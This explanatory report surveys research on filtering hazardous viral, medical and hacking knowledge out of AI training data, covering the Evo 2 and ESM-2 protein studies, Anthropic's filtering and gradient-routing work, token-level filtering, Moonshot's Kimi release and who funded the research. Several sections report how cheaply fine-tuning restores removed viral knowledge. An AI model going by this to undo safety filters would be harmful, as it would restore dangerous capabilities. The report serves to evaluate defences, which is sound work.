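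Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, used a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 and measured three abilities:

- **Predicting viral genomes.** The team collected about 10 million sequences from viruses found in humans and measured how well the model predicted them.
- **Predicting the effects of mutations.** The model scored about 156,000 mutations of human viruses, and the team compared its ranking with laboratory measurements. The measure is a rank correlation, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.
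- **Predicting virulence.** The team tried to predict how lethal 369 influenza samples were to mice from the model's internal activity.

Evo 2 began with a correlation of 0.034 on the mutation test. Fine-tuning on viral sequences raised this to 0.164, close to the score of ESM-2, an older protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. The fine-tuning took 28.9 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, which would cost about $116 at $4 an hour.

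The team also tested whether restoring Evo 2's knowledge of some viruses would restore its knowledge of others. After less than one chip-hour of fine-tuning on the other species in a genus, the model predicted the held-out species as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training data. The effect was much weaker across genera, the next level up in biological classification. Predictions improved by about 20 percent in one experiment and not significantly in the other. A filter that removes only a few named species would therefore be easy to undo with data on their relatives.

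Most surprisingly, the team could predict the effects of mutations without any fine-tuning. They trained linear probes, like those Li and colleagues had used, on Evo 2's internal activity, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.159, about as good as the fine-tuned model's. For virulence, the best correlation was 0.46. Wei and colleagues conclude that the filtered model had probably acquired harmful knowledge during pretraining anyway.

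As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that had never trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2's probe did 53 percent better on mutations and 77 percent better on virulence. From those figures, Llama's correlations work out to about 0.10 and 0.26, more than half of Evo 2's in both cases. Much of what the probes found may therefore be patterns that almost any large model would pick up from strings of letters. Evo 2's advantage is still evidence that it contains information relevant to viruses, perhaps because it was trained on other organisms, which share some biology with viruses.

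Wei and colleagues say that the correlations are modest, that Evo 2's current abilities are not easy to exploit, and that filtering is not useless. They tested virulence only for influenza and studied only one model.

The study also lacked an unfiltered version of Evo 2. ESM-2 is a different kind of model with different training data, so comparing the two cannot show how much ability the filter removed. A second group, which included Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook of Oxford, had the same problem when it fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes in November 2025. Measuring the filter's effect required training pairs of models that differed only in their data.

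### How the protein study worked

Maiwald and Crook did this with UK AISI. Maiwald, who also works at SecureBio, is a joint first author of the study, and Crook is joint senior author with Felix Jackson of UK AISI. The other authors include Lennart Justen of the Broad Institute, a biomedical research center in Massachusetts, and two independent researchers. The team trained the models on Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol.

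Maiwald and colleagues used the design of Meta's ESM-2 because it is one of the most widely used protein models and its training is fairly well documented. They pretrained 23 models in five sizes, with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. Every model trained for the same number of steps, on about 315 billion tokens, each roughly one amino acid. The unfiltered models trained on about 49.5 million protein sequences from a public database.

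The filters were nested, so each one removed everything that the narrower ones did:

| Filter | What it removed | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Tier 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Tier 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Tier 0 | All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

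Tier 2 has about the same scope as the Evo 2 filter. Tier 0 is much broader than the other tiers because proteins in bacteria, animals and other organisms can resemble viral ones. About four-fifths of the sequences it removed were not labeled as viral. For tiers 2 and 3, the team trained models only up to 650 million parameters.

Two narrower groups, influenza A and pathogens of concern, were used only for testing. The pathogens of concern were human viruses on official lists that governments use to control exports or restrict laboratory access.

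The team then compared each filtered model with the unfiltered model of the same size on three tasks:

- **Predicting hidden amino acids.** The researchers hid one amino acid at a time and measured the model's loss, using 5,161 viral and 3,000 other proteins that they had kept out of training.
- **Predicting the effects of mutations.** As in BioRiskEval, they compared the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory results. They used 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins.
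- **Predicting contacts.** A folded protein brings together amino acids that are far apart in the chain. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to predict which pairs touch, then tested it on 1,403 viral proteins and the same number of others.

### What filtering removed

Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins, and the loss grew with model size. These are the changes under tier 1, compared with unfiltered models of the same size:

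| Parameters | Rise in loss on viral proteins | Change in correlation on viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

A rise of 0.173 in the loss means the model gives the correct amino acid a probability about 16 percent lower on average. The mutation results are statistically significant only for the two largest model sizes. Contact prediction on viral proteins fell by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and 2.8 points at 3 billion.

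Filtering barely affected performance on other proteins, a clearer result than O'Brien and colleagues had with text. The loss changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size, and contact prediction improved slightly at 3 billion parameters. Even tier 0, which removed almost 2 million non-viral sequences, did not measurably harm predictions of other proteins.

The effect grows with size because filtered models improve less on viruses as they get larger. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196, while the tier 1 model's rose by 0.071, about a third as much. The filtered models' improvement presumably came from applying what they learned from other proteins. The growing effect matches the earlier studies of language models, though each protein model had only one training run.

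Broader filters also worked better at larger sizes. At 650 million parameters, tier 0 removed 42 times as many sequences as tier 3 but raised the loss only 1.6 times as much. Removing similar non-viral proteins as well as viral ones added more than twice as much benefit at 3 billion parameters as at 650 million. The models trained for less than a third as long as the original ESM-2, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still widening when training stopped. The results may therefore understate the effect of filtering on a fully trained model.

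### The concentration in one viral family

The filter's effect was uneven across viral families, which the averages don't show. At 3 billion parameters, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5 percent of the total rise in loss among the viral families with enough test proteins to measure. They also accounted for just over half of the drop on the mutation test, although they supplied only 6 of the 31 sets of measurements. They were the only family for which the team could be confident that mutation predictions got worse.

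The effect was much smaller for many of the viruses that a safety filter is meant to cover. At 650 million parameters, the tier 1 filter raised the loss by 0.361 on the group of human-infecting viruses that contains most of the retroviruses, by 0.070 on pathogens of concern and by only 0.008 on influenza A. On the mutation test, filtering hardly changed even the largest model's results for the family that includes influenza.

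Filtering reduced ESM-2's performance mainly on retroviral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues suggest this is because their unfiltered models predicted retroviruses far better than any other viral family. Filtering tended to reduce performance most where the unfiltered model was strongest, and the unfiltered model already predicted most other viruses poorly. ESM-2 is also weaker on viral proteins than some other protein models, so filtering might have a broader effect on a stronger model.

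The filters also had little effect on the virus families left in the data. At 650 million parameters, removing the families that infect humans did not generally worsen the model's predictions for other viruses. This agrees with BioRiskEval's finding that what a model learns about one virus carries over easily to close relatives but much less to distant ones. A developer can therefore filter out particular families without greatly hindering research on the rest, but must name every family of concern.

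### What it cost to undo

The team fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed and recorded how much computing it took to match the unfiltered model of the same size. They checked performance only at intervals, so each cost is a range. The table converts their figures to dollars at the study's rate of $4 per chip-hour:

| Parameters | Predicting hidden amino acids | Predicting the effects of mutations |
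|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under $1 | Under $1 |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 | Under $1 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

Even the longest recovery used at most 0.4 percent as many tokens as pretraining. It slightly worsened predictions on non-viral proteins, but by much less than it improved those on viral ones.

The figures for hidden amino acids come from the slowest group to recover, made up of viruses that infect bacteria and unclassified viruses. Recovery cost about $4 to $6 on pathogens of concern at 650 million parameters, and no more than $2 on influenza A. The headline range of $47 to $79 therefore probably overstates the protection against the viruses that matter most for safety.

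The largest tier 0 model also regained some ability without any viral data. When the team fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 percent of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. The same training improved the unfiltered model too, so it kept a clear lead. Ordinary scientific use can therefore weaken this filter slightly by accident. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles in *Deep Ignorance* had no such effect, but those articles were much further from the missing subject.

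The team did not expect larger models to need more training to recover. They thought larger models might need less data, because larger models usually learn more from each example. Their larger models did improve faster, but not by enough to make up for the larger gap they had to close.

The results for protein models differ from earlier work on language models. When the task was predicting hidden amino acids, larger protein models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford's study of token-level filtering did not find this pattern in language models. In the EPFL team's experiments, the amount of medical text needed to undo ordinary document filtering fell slightly as the models grew.

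Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers measured recovery. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining data, so the share of data needed for recovery rises whenever the amount does. In a study that gives larger models more data, the share can fall even if the amount rises. The subjects also differ. A language model trained without medical papers still learns a lot about medicine from ordinary text, while a protein model has fewer indirect sources on a viral family. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

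Maiwald and colleagues write that the cost of undoing a filter could plausibly become a serious obstacle for much larger models, but their figures make that hard to judge. The cost rose considerably faster than model size between 150 million and 650 million parameters, and about as fast as model size between 650 million and 3 billion. If growth continued at a rate between those two, undoing a filter on a 30-billion-parameter protein model would cost several hundred to a few thousand dollars, which would stop a casual user but not a funded group. This estimate assumes that nobody finds a cheaper attack, but the team tested only one kind of fine-tuning and thinks cheaper methods may well exist.

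The study could also help attackers by showing how little protection the filters give. The team decided that developers and governments needed to know this, but withheld the models, the filtered and removed data, and the fine-tuning code. EleutherAI, by contrast, released its filtered models. UK AISI's decision to withhold its materials is easier to defend for a model whose missing data is public, but it means outsiders who want to check the results must pay for their own pretraining.

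### Filtering as a reason for open release

A developer who filters viruses out of the training data can truthfully say that the released model is worse at tasks involving them. Evo 2's developers reported its low scores on human viruses, but those scores describe only the model as downloaded, not what it can do after someone has modified it. In light of BioRiskEval and the protein study, a developer who cites filtering as grounds for releasing weights should also report the results of fine-tuning attacks and how much the attacks cost.

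An average across all viruses is not enough either. In the protein study, a developer could have reported a large, statistically significant drop in performance on viral proteins even though the model's performance on influenza hardly changed. Results for each virus family would show whether the filter affected the viruses that justified it.

O'Brien and colleagues' argument that attackers will struggle to find data is also weaker for biological models than for language models. Most viral protein sequences are already in public databases, so Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding data out of their estimates. An attacker would still need some skill with machine learning, but GovAI warns that language models can help people remove safeguards from open-weight biological models. The attacker could also start from a model trained without filtering, such as the original ESM-2.

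Both studies measured scientific prediction, not the ability to cause harm, and no established test connects the two for models of this kind. The results therefore don't show that Evo 2 or ESM3-open should have stayed closed. A developer might reasonably release a filtered model because its abilities are too modest to be dangerous even after fine-tuning. To support that argument, the developer needs to test the model with the missing knowledge restored.

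For a model that would be dangerous without its filter, Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the model or to the data. Maiwald and Crook have also worked on a proposal to restrict some pathogen data. The protein study partly supports restricting data, because the models learned little about a viral family unless they had data from that family. Restrictions would do little about sequences already public, but they could keep new and more sensitive measurements, such as which mutations help a virus spread, out of the original training data and away from attackers.

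## AI companies' research and practice

The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open named the viruses they left out of the training data. Companies that build leading language models usually disclose less about the models they release, although some of their researchers publish detailed experiments on smaller ones. Most of this research involves Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Companies don't necessarily use the methods their staff publish. For example, Anthropic's partners state that its products don't use one of the methods described below.

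### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues described a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, published in August 2025, the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic's safety policy commits the company to limiting how much its models spread such information.

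The team needed a classifier to score every document in the pretraining data, and tried six approaches. The one that used the least compute counted the names of hazardous substances and organisms. The one that used the most prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's strongest models, to compare each document with a written description of harmful content. Another used two language models, one of them specialized in CBRN text. If the specialized model predicted a document much better than the ordinary model did, the document was probably harmful.

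The team had no labeled documents to compare these classifiers on, so they generated some with Claude. Claude wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version of Claude without refusal training wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. The Sonnet classifier scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of harmful documents caught, where 1 is perfect. A much smaller model that the team had fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94. Running Sonnet on all the pretraining data would have cost too much, so the team used the small classifier instead.

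The team then pretrained pairs of models, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so both models were trained on the same number of documents. At the filter setting they chose, the score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so filtering cut the model's margin above chance by a third. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly, but the mathematics results were too noisy to interpret.

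Anthropic's summary describes this 2.9-point drop as a 33 percent reduction, which is correct but sounds larger. The unfiltered model also had little hazardous knowledge to lose, since it scored well below what a model could get on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. EleutherAI's unfiltered model scored much further above chance, and the team's strong filter removed nearly half of that lead. The two teams used different models, data and filters, but filtering lowered scores in both cases.

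Chen and colleagues also combined the small classifier with the Sonnet classifier in a two-step filter. This filter failed, as the resulting model scored slightly higher on WMDP than the unfiltered one, even though the Sonnet classifier had ranked first in the earlier comparison. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the ones Claude wrote. A developer therefore can't choose a filter from its classification score alone and has to pretrain models to find out whether it works.

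The team described the size of their models only as "medium" and did not publish the amount of training data or the share they removed. They left tamper resistance to future work, including how much knowledge an attacker could restore through fine-tuning or by supplying information in the prompt. They also suggested filtering out AI research papers that describe how a model could deceive its developers or sabotage their work.

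### How marked parameters absorb knowledge

Every training data filter misses some hazardous documents, and the model learns from them. Shilov and colleagues designed Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) to limit the effect of those documents. Shilov did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and several Anthropic employees were co-authors. SGTM is a version of gradient routing, a form of knowledge localization that Alex Cloud and others introduced in 2024.

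After a model predicts a piece of text during training, the training algorithm calculates a gradient for each parameter, which shows which way and how far to move it to improve the prediction. Normally the algorithm then moves every parameter. When a text carries a biology label, SGTM sets the gradients of the unmarked parameters to zero, so that only the marked ones learn from it. The researchers set the marked parameters themselves to zero after training.

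Text with an uncertain label still changes the whole model, so a biology article with such a label can add knowledge to the unmarked parameters too. But much of the adjustment goes to the marked parameters, because by then they have learned from many labeled biology articles and are the best suited to predicting more biology. When the researchers measured the gradients in their experiment with English and Spanish stories, unlabeled Spanish text mostly changed the marked parameters.

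The team also used that experiment to test how many labeling errors each method could tolerate. They trained models with 64 million parameters and moved a growing share of the Spanish stories into the unlabeled data. With filtering, the model's Spanish improved quickly once even a few stories slipped through. SGTM's effect weakened more slowly, and it removed more Spanish than filtering at every error rate above zero, though it left the model somewhat worse at English. Among models with 8 million to 64 million parameters, the larger ones leaked less Spanish into the unmarked parameters. This is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

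The original version of gradient routing did worse on both languages. It blocks the learning signal as it passes back through the network's activations. This also distorts the signal reaching other parameters, and it still lets some of the unwanted knowledge through. SGTM lets the signal pass and cancels only the final changes to the unmarked parameters.

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and used an ordinary content classifier to find the biology articles. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed those articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any level of general knowledge, the SGTM model had less knowledge of biology than either filtered model. SGTM took about 6 percent more computation than ordinary training to reach the same level of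 general knowledge.

They then fine-tuned each model on biology until it did as well as one that had never had any knowledge removed:

| Method | Biology text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |
| SGTM | 92 million tokens |

SGTM lasted seven times as long as RMU, the unlearning method from the WMDP paper. It lasted only slightly longer than weak filtering and no longer than strict filtering. Its advantage over strict filtering is that the model can still learn from the medicine and chemistry articles. If a developer had a near-perfect classifier and didn't need the removed knowledge, filtering would be simpler and about as durable.

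### From one removable part to several

In a post about its work on removable modules, Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each version of a model with different knowledge needs its own training run. It considers this prohibitively expensive for the most capable models.

AE Studio and Anthropic developed removable modules as an alternative. Roland and colleagues call the method Gradient Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM). Each module attaches to a shared core, and switching off the virology module should leave a model much like one whose developers had filtered virology out of its training data. The modules work independently, so four of them could provide 16 combinations of knowledge from one training run.

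Earlier work on gradient routing was limited by the size of its models. Roland and colleagues tested models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the largest about 20 times the size of the SGTM model trained on Wikipedia. Across that range, the modules approximated models trained separately on filtered data. The researchers call the work preliminary and state that Anthropic has not applied it to its production models.

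GRAM suits a company that keeps its model on its own servers, where it can decide which modules each customer may use. It also creates a new risk, because someone who stole the complete model would get every module. A developer releasing an open-weight model would have to delete the sensitive modules first, and would then rely on the same kind of tamper resistance as any other removal method.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) later applied gradient routing to larger models, of up to 32 billion parameters, but to remove unwanted behavior rather than knowledge. The study attaches small removable parts to a finished model and routes the unwanted behavior into them during further training. The finished model does not change, so it keeps all the knowledge it gained in pretraining. The largest model on which gradient routing has been tested for removing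 knowledge has 5 billion parameters.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Neil Rathi, of Anthropic and Stanford University, and Alec Radford, an independent researcher, took a different approach to the problem of imprecise filters. Radford had led the work on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model trained on English documents. The model still learned some basic French because a few of those documents contained French phrases. A filter that removes whole documents can remove those phrases only by also discarding the English text around them.

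In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the pair used medicine as their proxy for hazardous knowledge and tried to preserve biology. A small classifier judged every token in the training data, and they tested two ways of treating the tokens it flagged:

- **Loss masking.** The model reads the flagged tokens, but training ignores how well it predicts them. If a detective novel explains how a burglar picks a lock, the model sees the explanation and can use it to predict the rest of the scene. It gets no practice at producing the explanation itself.
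- **Removal.** A blank marker replaces each flagged token, and training ignores the model's predictions there too. The model never sees the explanation, but it has to make sense of a passage with holes in it.

Loss masking keeps the text coherent, but a model may learn something about a subject just from reading it as context. Removal prevents this.

Both methods depend on labels for individual tokens, which rarely exist. Rathi and Radford created them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into often recognizable patterns, such as one that appears in medical text. They used those labels to train a classifier that takes less compute to run. Running it on the whole dataset takes a small fraction of the compute needed for pretraining.

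In one study, researchers pretrained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and compared how well the models predicted medical text. With token removal, the largest model only matched an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth as much computation. With document filtering, it matched one trained with about one-thirtieth as much. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

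The 7,000-fold figure is less precise than it sounds because it seems to depend on extending the trend below the smallest model the team trained. They increased the training data in proportion to model size, so by a rough calculation their smallest model used about 900 times less computation than their largest. An unfiltered model with 7,000 times less would be smaller than any they trained. The large difference between token and document filtering is a more reliable result.

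The authors acknowledge that testing models on text prediction also favors loss masking, which acts directly on those predictions. They therefore fine-tuned their largest models to answer questions. The filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, but did not do noticeably worse on biology or other subjects. On health questions that people commonly search for online, answers from models trained with token filtering were about ten times less likely to be correct. Document filtering had a smaller effect.

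Models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did, although earlier studies of toxic text had led some researchers to fear that filtering would make models harder to control. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' view that facts and tendencies respond differently to filtering, since a model needs to recognize a medical question to refuse it but doesn't need to know the answer.

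Classifier errors still weaken the filter. A developer can compensate by flagging more tokens, including many harmless ones. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, even a poor classifier could work well this way with enough pretraining compute.

Filtering that greatly slows learning during pretraining does not make the knowledge equally hard to restore. Rathi and Radford found that filtering resisted fine-tuning about ten times better than a leading unlearning method. But in Glarou and Jaggi's attacks on models with about a billion parameters, undoing token filtering took only about twice as much medical text as undoing document filtering, a far smaller difference than their pretraining slowdowns of 7,000 and 30 times might suggest.

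None of these experiments required a company's full resources. The largest token-filtering models were trained on eight Nvidia H200 chips. The researchers chose medicine because they could not afford models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Their Anthropic connection evidently did not give them enough computing power to test the method on such models.

### What companies disclose about released models

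Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers use "basic data filtering" for safety, citing reports from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Shilov and colleagues describe the practice as increasingly common and include Anthropic among their examples. The companies' reports usually describe it in a few sentences.

OpenAI gives more detail than most companies about what its filter targets. In the model card published with its 2025 open-weight gpt-oss models, it wrote that it had filtered pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge." It reused the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) filters from GPT-4o. Fortune reported that Stella Biderman of EleutherAI pointed to GPT-4o and gpt-oss as hints of what OpenAI does.

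OpenAI did not disclose what share of the data it removed or compare gpt-oss with an unfiltered version. Meta's later tests suggest that the filter left in much of the knowledge that WMDP tests as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, since gpt-oss-120b did about as well on WMDP's biology questions as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The filter may still have removed the more sensitive material that WMDP deliberately leaves out, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell.

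Google and Meta have described broader filters with less emphasis on weapons. Google's technical report on Gemma 3, an open-weight model from 2025, describes filtering data to reduce unsafe output and remove certain personal information. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes excluding websites with adult content, large amounts of personal information or material that its safety standards rank as harmful. Neither description indicates how much virology the model's training data contained.

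Reflection, an American company, published a much longer report with its first open-weight model in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how Reflection curated 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining data, but the company's content filters target personal data and sexual content. Reflection tested the finished model on biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking. It also trained Beam to turn down harmful requests and reports that the model refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of them, though fine-tuning can weaken that training. Filtering for privacy and decency has a different purpose from removing hazardous knowledge, and a developer that says it filters for "safety" may mean only privacy and decency.

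Anthropic has published more research on removal than any of these companies, but that research doesn't show what hazardous knowledge Claude lacks. Chen and colleagues reported on experimental models and did not name a released model that used their filter.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by November 4. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed data related to cybersecurity while keeping general coding tasks. Unlike most other developers, Moonshot provided a score for a released model with and without the removal.

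The model is an upgrade of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, so Moonshot did not start again with filtered pretraining data. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. It traced the improvement to two sources and removed both. One was security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final fine-tuning. The other was a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding.

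It measured the effect on an internal test built from recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
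|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but eliminated only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. Most of the new hacking ability evidently had other sources, probably better general programming. Finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same skill as finding one to fix, and Moonshot wanted the model to keep finding flaws to fix. A biology filter can target facts that appear in a small share of documents, but a hacking filter has no such clear target, which may be why filtering achieved less here.

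Moonshot said that it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability," where the absolute frontier includes closed models. It said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, such as organizations whose old software rarely gets a security review.

In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on an attack against a simulated corporate network. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. In a separate test, ExploitBench, K3 failed to run its own code on any of 41 tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Yet it solved a third of the tasks in Moonshot's test, which requires the same result. Moonshot's test is probably easier,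 so a score of 81 percent on it should not be taken as the model's success rate against real targets.

The released K3.1 Pro is still far more capable than K3. UK AISI tested it on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses, where it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. The result is consistent with Moonshot's stated aim, because Anthropic had stronger closed models by then. But even after the removal, the release gave more hacking ability to anyone with the hardware to run the model.

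Z.AI, another Chinese developer, did the opposite with GLM-5.3. It added data and training tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws, hoping to produce a better programming agent. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model became so good at finding flaws that the company delayed publishing its weights. A delay gives defenders time to repair their software but leaves the model just as capable. Moonshot's removal changes the model itself, but anyone can try to restore the missing ability by fine-tuning on public security material.

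### Why companies disclose so little

EleutherAI attributes AI companies' secrecy to competition and the risk of copyright suits. "They are incredibly secretive, and don't really tell you anything," Biderman told Fortune. She thought companies could easily do the kind of filtering described in *Deep Ignorance*, but that outsiders had no way of knowing whether they did.

Both motives are plausible and would explain why companies don't publish their datasets, but they are less convincing as reasons for not reporting a filter's effect. Chen and colleagues described their classifiers and gave scores before and after filtering without identifying any sources of training data. Moonshot did something similar for a commercial model. A pair of test scores also wouldn't show attackers which material to add back, though a company could argue that a detailed description would.

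To measure a pretraining filter properly, a developer has to compare the filtered model with a second one pretrained without the filter, which would be very expensive for a leading model. Moonshot avoided this expense by making its changes after pretraining. Other companies could run the comparison on a smaller model, as Anthropic did, and report how much smaller it is than their leading model.

Companies have given more reasons for not relying on filtering than for not describing it. Besides Anthropic's objection to training separate models, Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards there, gave further reasons on X in 2026. He wrote that Anthropic had looked into filtering for chemical and biological weapons and found that removing only the most specific information had little effect on what the models could do. Removing enough to make a real difference, he wrote, would probably have made them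 much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to matter less as models get better at looking things up. Anthropic preferred classifiers that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones.

This reasoning makes sense for a company that controls access to its models, but not for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the classifier. Wei's account is also hard to reconcile with the company's 2025 study, which concluded that filtering could reduce harmful knowledge without hurting useful abilities. The two may reflect different standards, since a drop of 2.9 points on WMDP can be a success in an experiment and still leave a much stronger model able to help with a weapon. Wei gave no scores, model sizes or amounts of data, so outside researchers can't check whether this explains the difference.

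Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, had run into the same difficulty with another company. He welcomed Anthropic's 2025 study because it reached the same broad conclusion as his own by a different method. But he found both results hard to reconcile with OpenAI's negative results, and called for more public research.

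## Who pays and who supplies the computing power

The main costs of the kind of public research O'Brien wants are experts' time and computing power. Donors interested in the risks of AI paid for most of the expert time behind WMDP. Computing power has come from cloud companies, public clusters in Britain and, for the largest filtering study, a commercial contract. The sums are small by the standards of the AI industry, and some of the people who award the money also work on the research.

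### The grant for the WMDP questions

The best-documented grant in this field paid for WMDP. It came through Manifund, a nonprofit that gives selected experts, called regrantors, a budget to award as they see fit. Dan Hendrycks was a regrantor. The researchers asked for $280,000 to pay consultants and contractors to write the questions. According to the grant's public record, Rachel Weinberg of Manifund approved the project but lowered the sum to $190,000 because that was all the money left for regrantors.

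Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), a donation appeal that reviews earlier grants, confirms the $190,000 and dates the payment to January 2024. The consortium released its questions two months later. Li and colleagues put the total cost at over $200,000, so the grant could have covered up to 95 percent of it. They don't mention Manifund in their acknowledgments.

The application proposed that the team write the questions, develop unlearning methods, and then report the results to NIST. Hendrycks cited the timing as a reason to fund the project. An executive order had just directed NIST to help develop standards for "dual-use foundation models," meaning general-purpose models that could also do serious harm, and he thought research now had a much better chance of shaping regulation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

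Hendrycks's main reservation was that the project was complex and had little time. Another concern in the application was that consultants might write about general biology and chemistry instead of the knowledge that leads to a hazard. To some extent they did, since the team later dropped some biology questions that had too little potential for misuse.

Under conflicts of interest, Hendrycks wrote, "I will be helping advise this project." He had also reviewed and approved the budget, and he later shared senior credit for the paper. He seems to have written at least part of the application, because its promise to help advise the two student leads, Alexander Pan and Nathaniel Li, is in the first person. Weinberg approved the grant, giving as the reason that such research fell within Manifund's scope. Nothing in the record shows that anyone outside the project judged its scientific merit.

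### Fellowships and donated computing

Other support went to individual researchers. Li and colleagues acknowledge three sources:

- The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety, named after a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, supported Pan.
- The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, supported Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski.
- ML Alignment Theory Scholars (MATS), a program that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, supported Dombrowski and Shashwat Goel.

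Fellowships like these usually cover a person's time across several projects, so they can't be added to the cost of WMDP.

*Deep Ignorance* relied more on borrowed machines. O'Brien and colleagues developed their filters on chips that CoreWeave had donated to EleutherAI. Prime Intellect, another computing company, helped when hardware failed during pretraining. The team used Isambard, a British research cluster, to run the attacks on the finished models, and they thank GW4, an alliance of four universities, and the Met Office, the national weather service, for maintaining it. The ERA fellowship in Cambridge partly funded O'Brien. UK AISI presumably paid its own staff, who were most of the authors.

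The largest known expense was the $476,000 computing contract for pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues give its value but don't name who paid.

### A grant for knowledge localization

Manifund's donors later paid for computing power for a project by Krishna Patel, then in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Alec Radford. They were working on mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only some of their parts, called experts. They aimed to steer hazardous knowledge into designated experts during pretraining so that a developer could switch those experts off.

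Patel's Manifund application, *Expanding proven isolation techniques to high-risk capability domains*, describes early results using medicine as a proxy for hazardous subjects. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, switching off the medical expert modules reduced medical performance to that of a model trained with about 250,000 times less computation. Recalibrating the model's outputs lowered that figure to about 62,500. Fully restoring its performance on US medical licensing questions took fine-tuning on about 500 million tokens. Patel wanted to extend the work to virology, nuclear science and larger models.

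She set out three possible budgets. Up to $12,000 would pay for two months on eight Nvidia H200 chips, $75,000 for six months on the same number, and $150,000 for six months on 16. MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program had supported the work until then.

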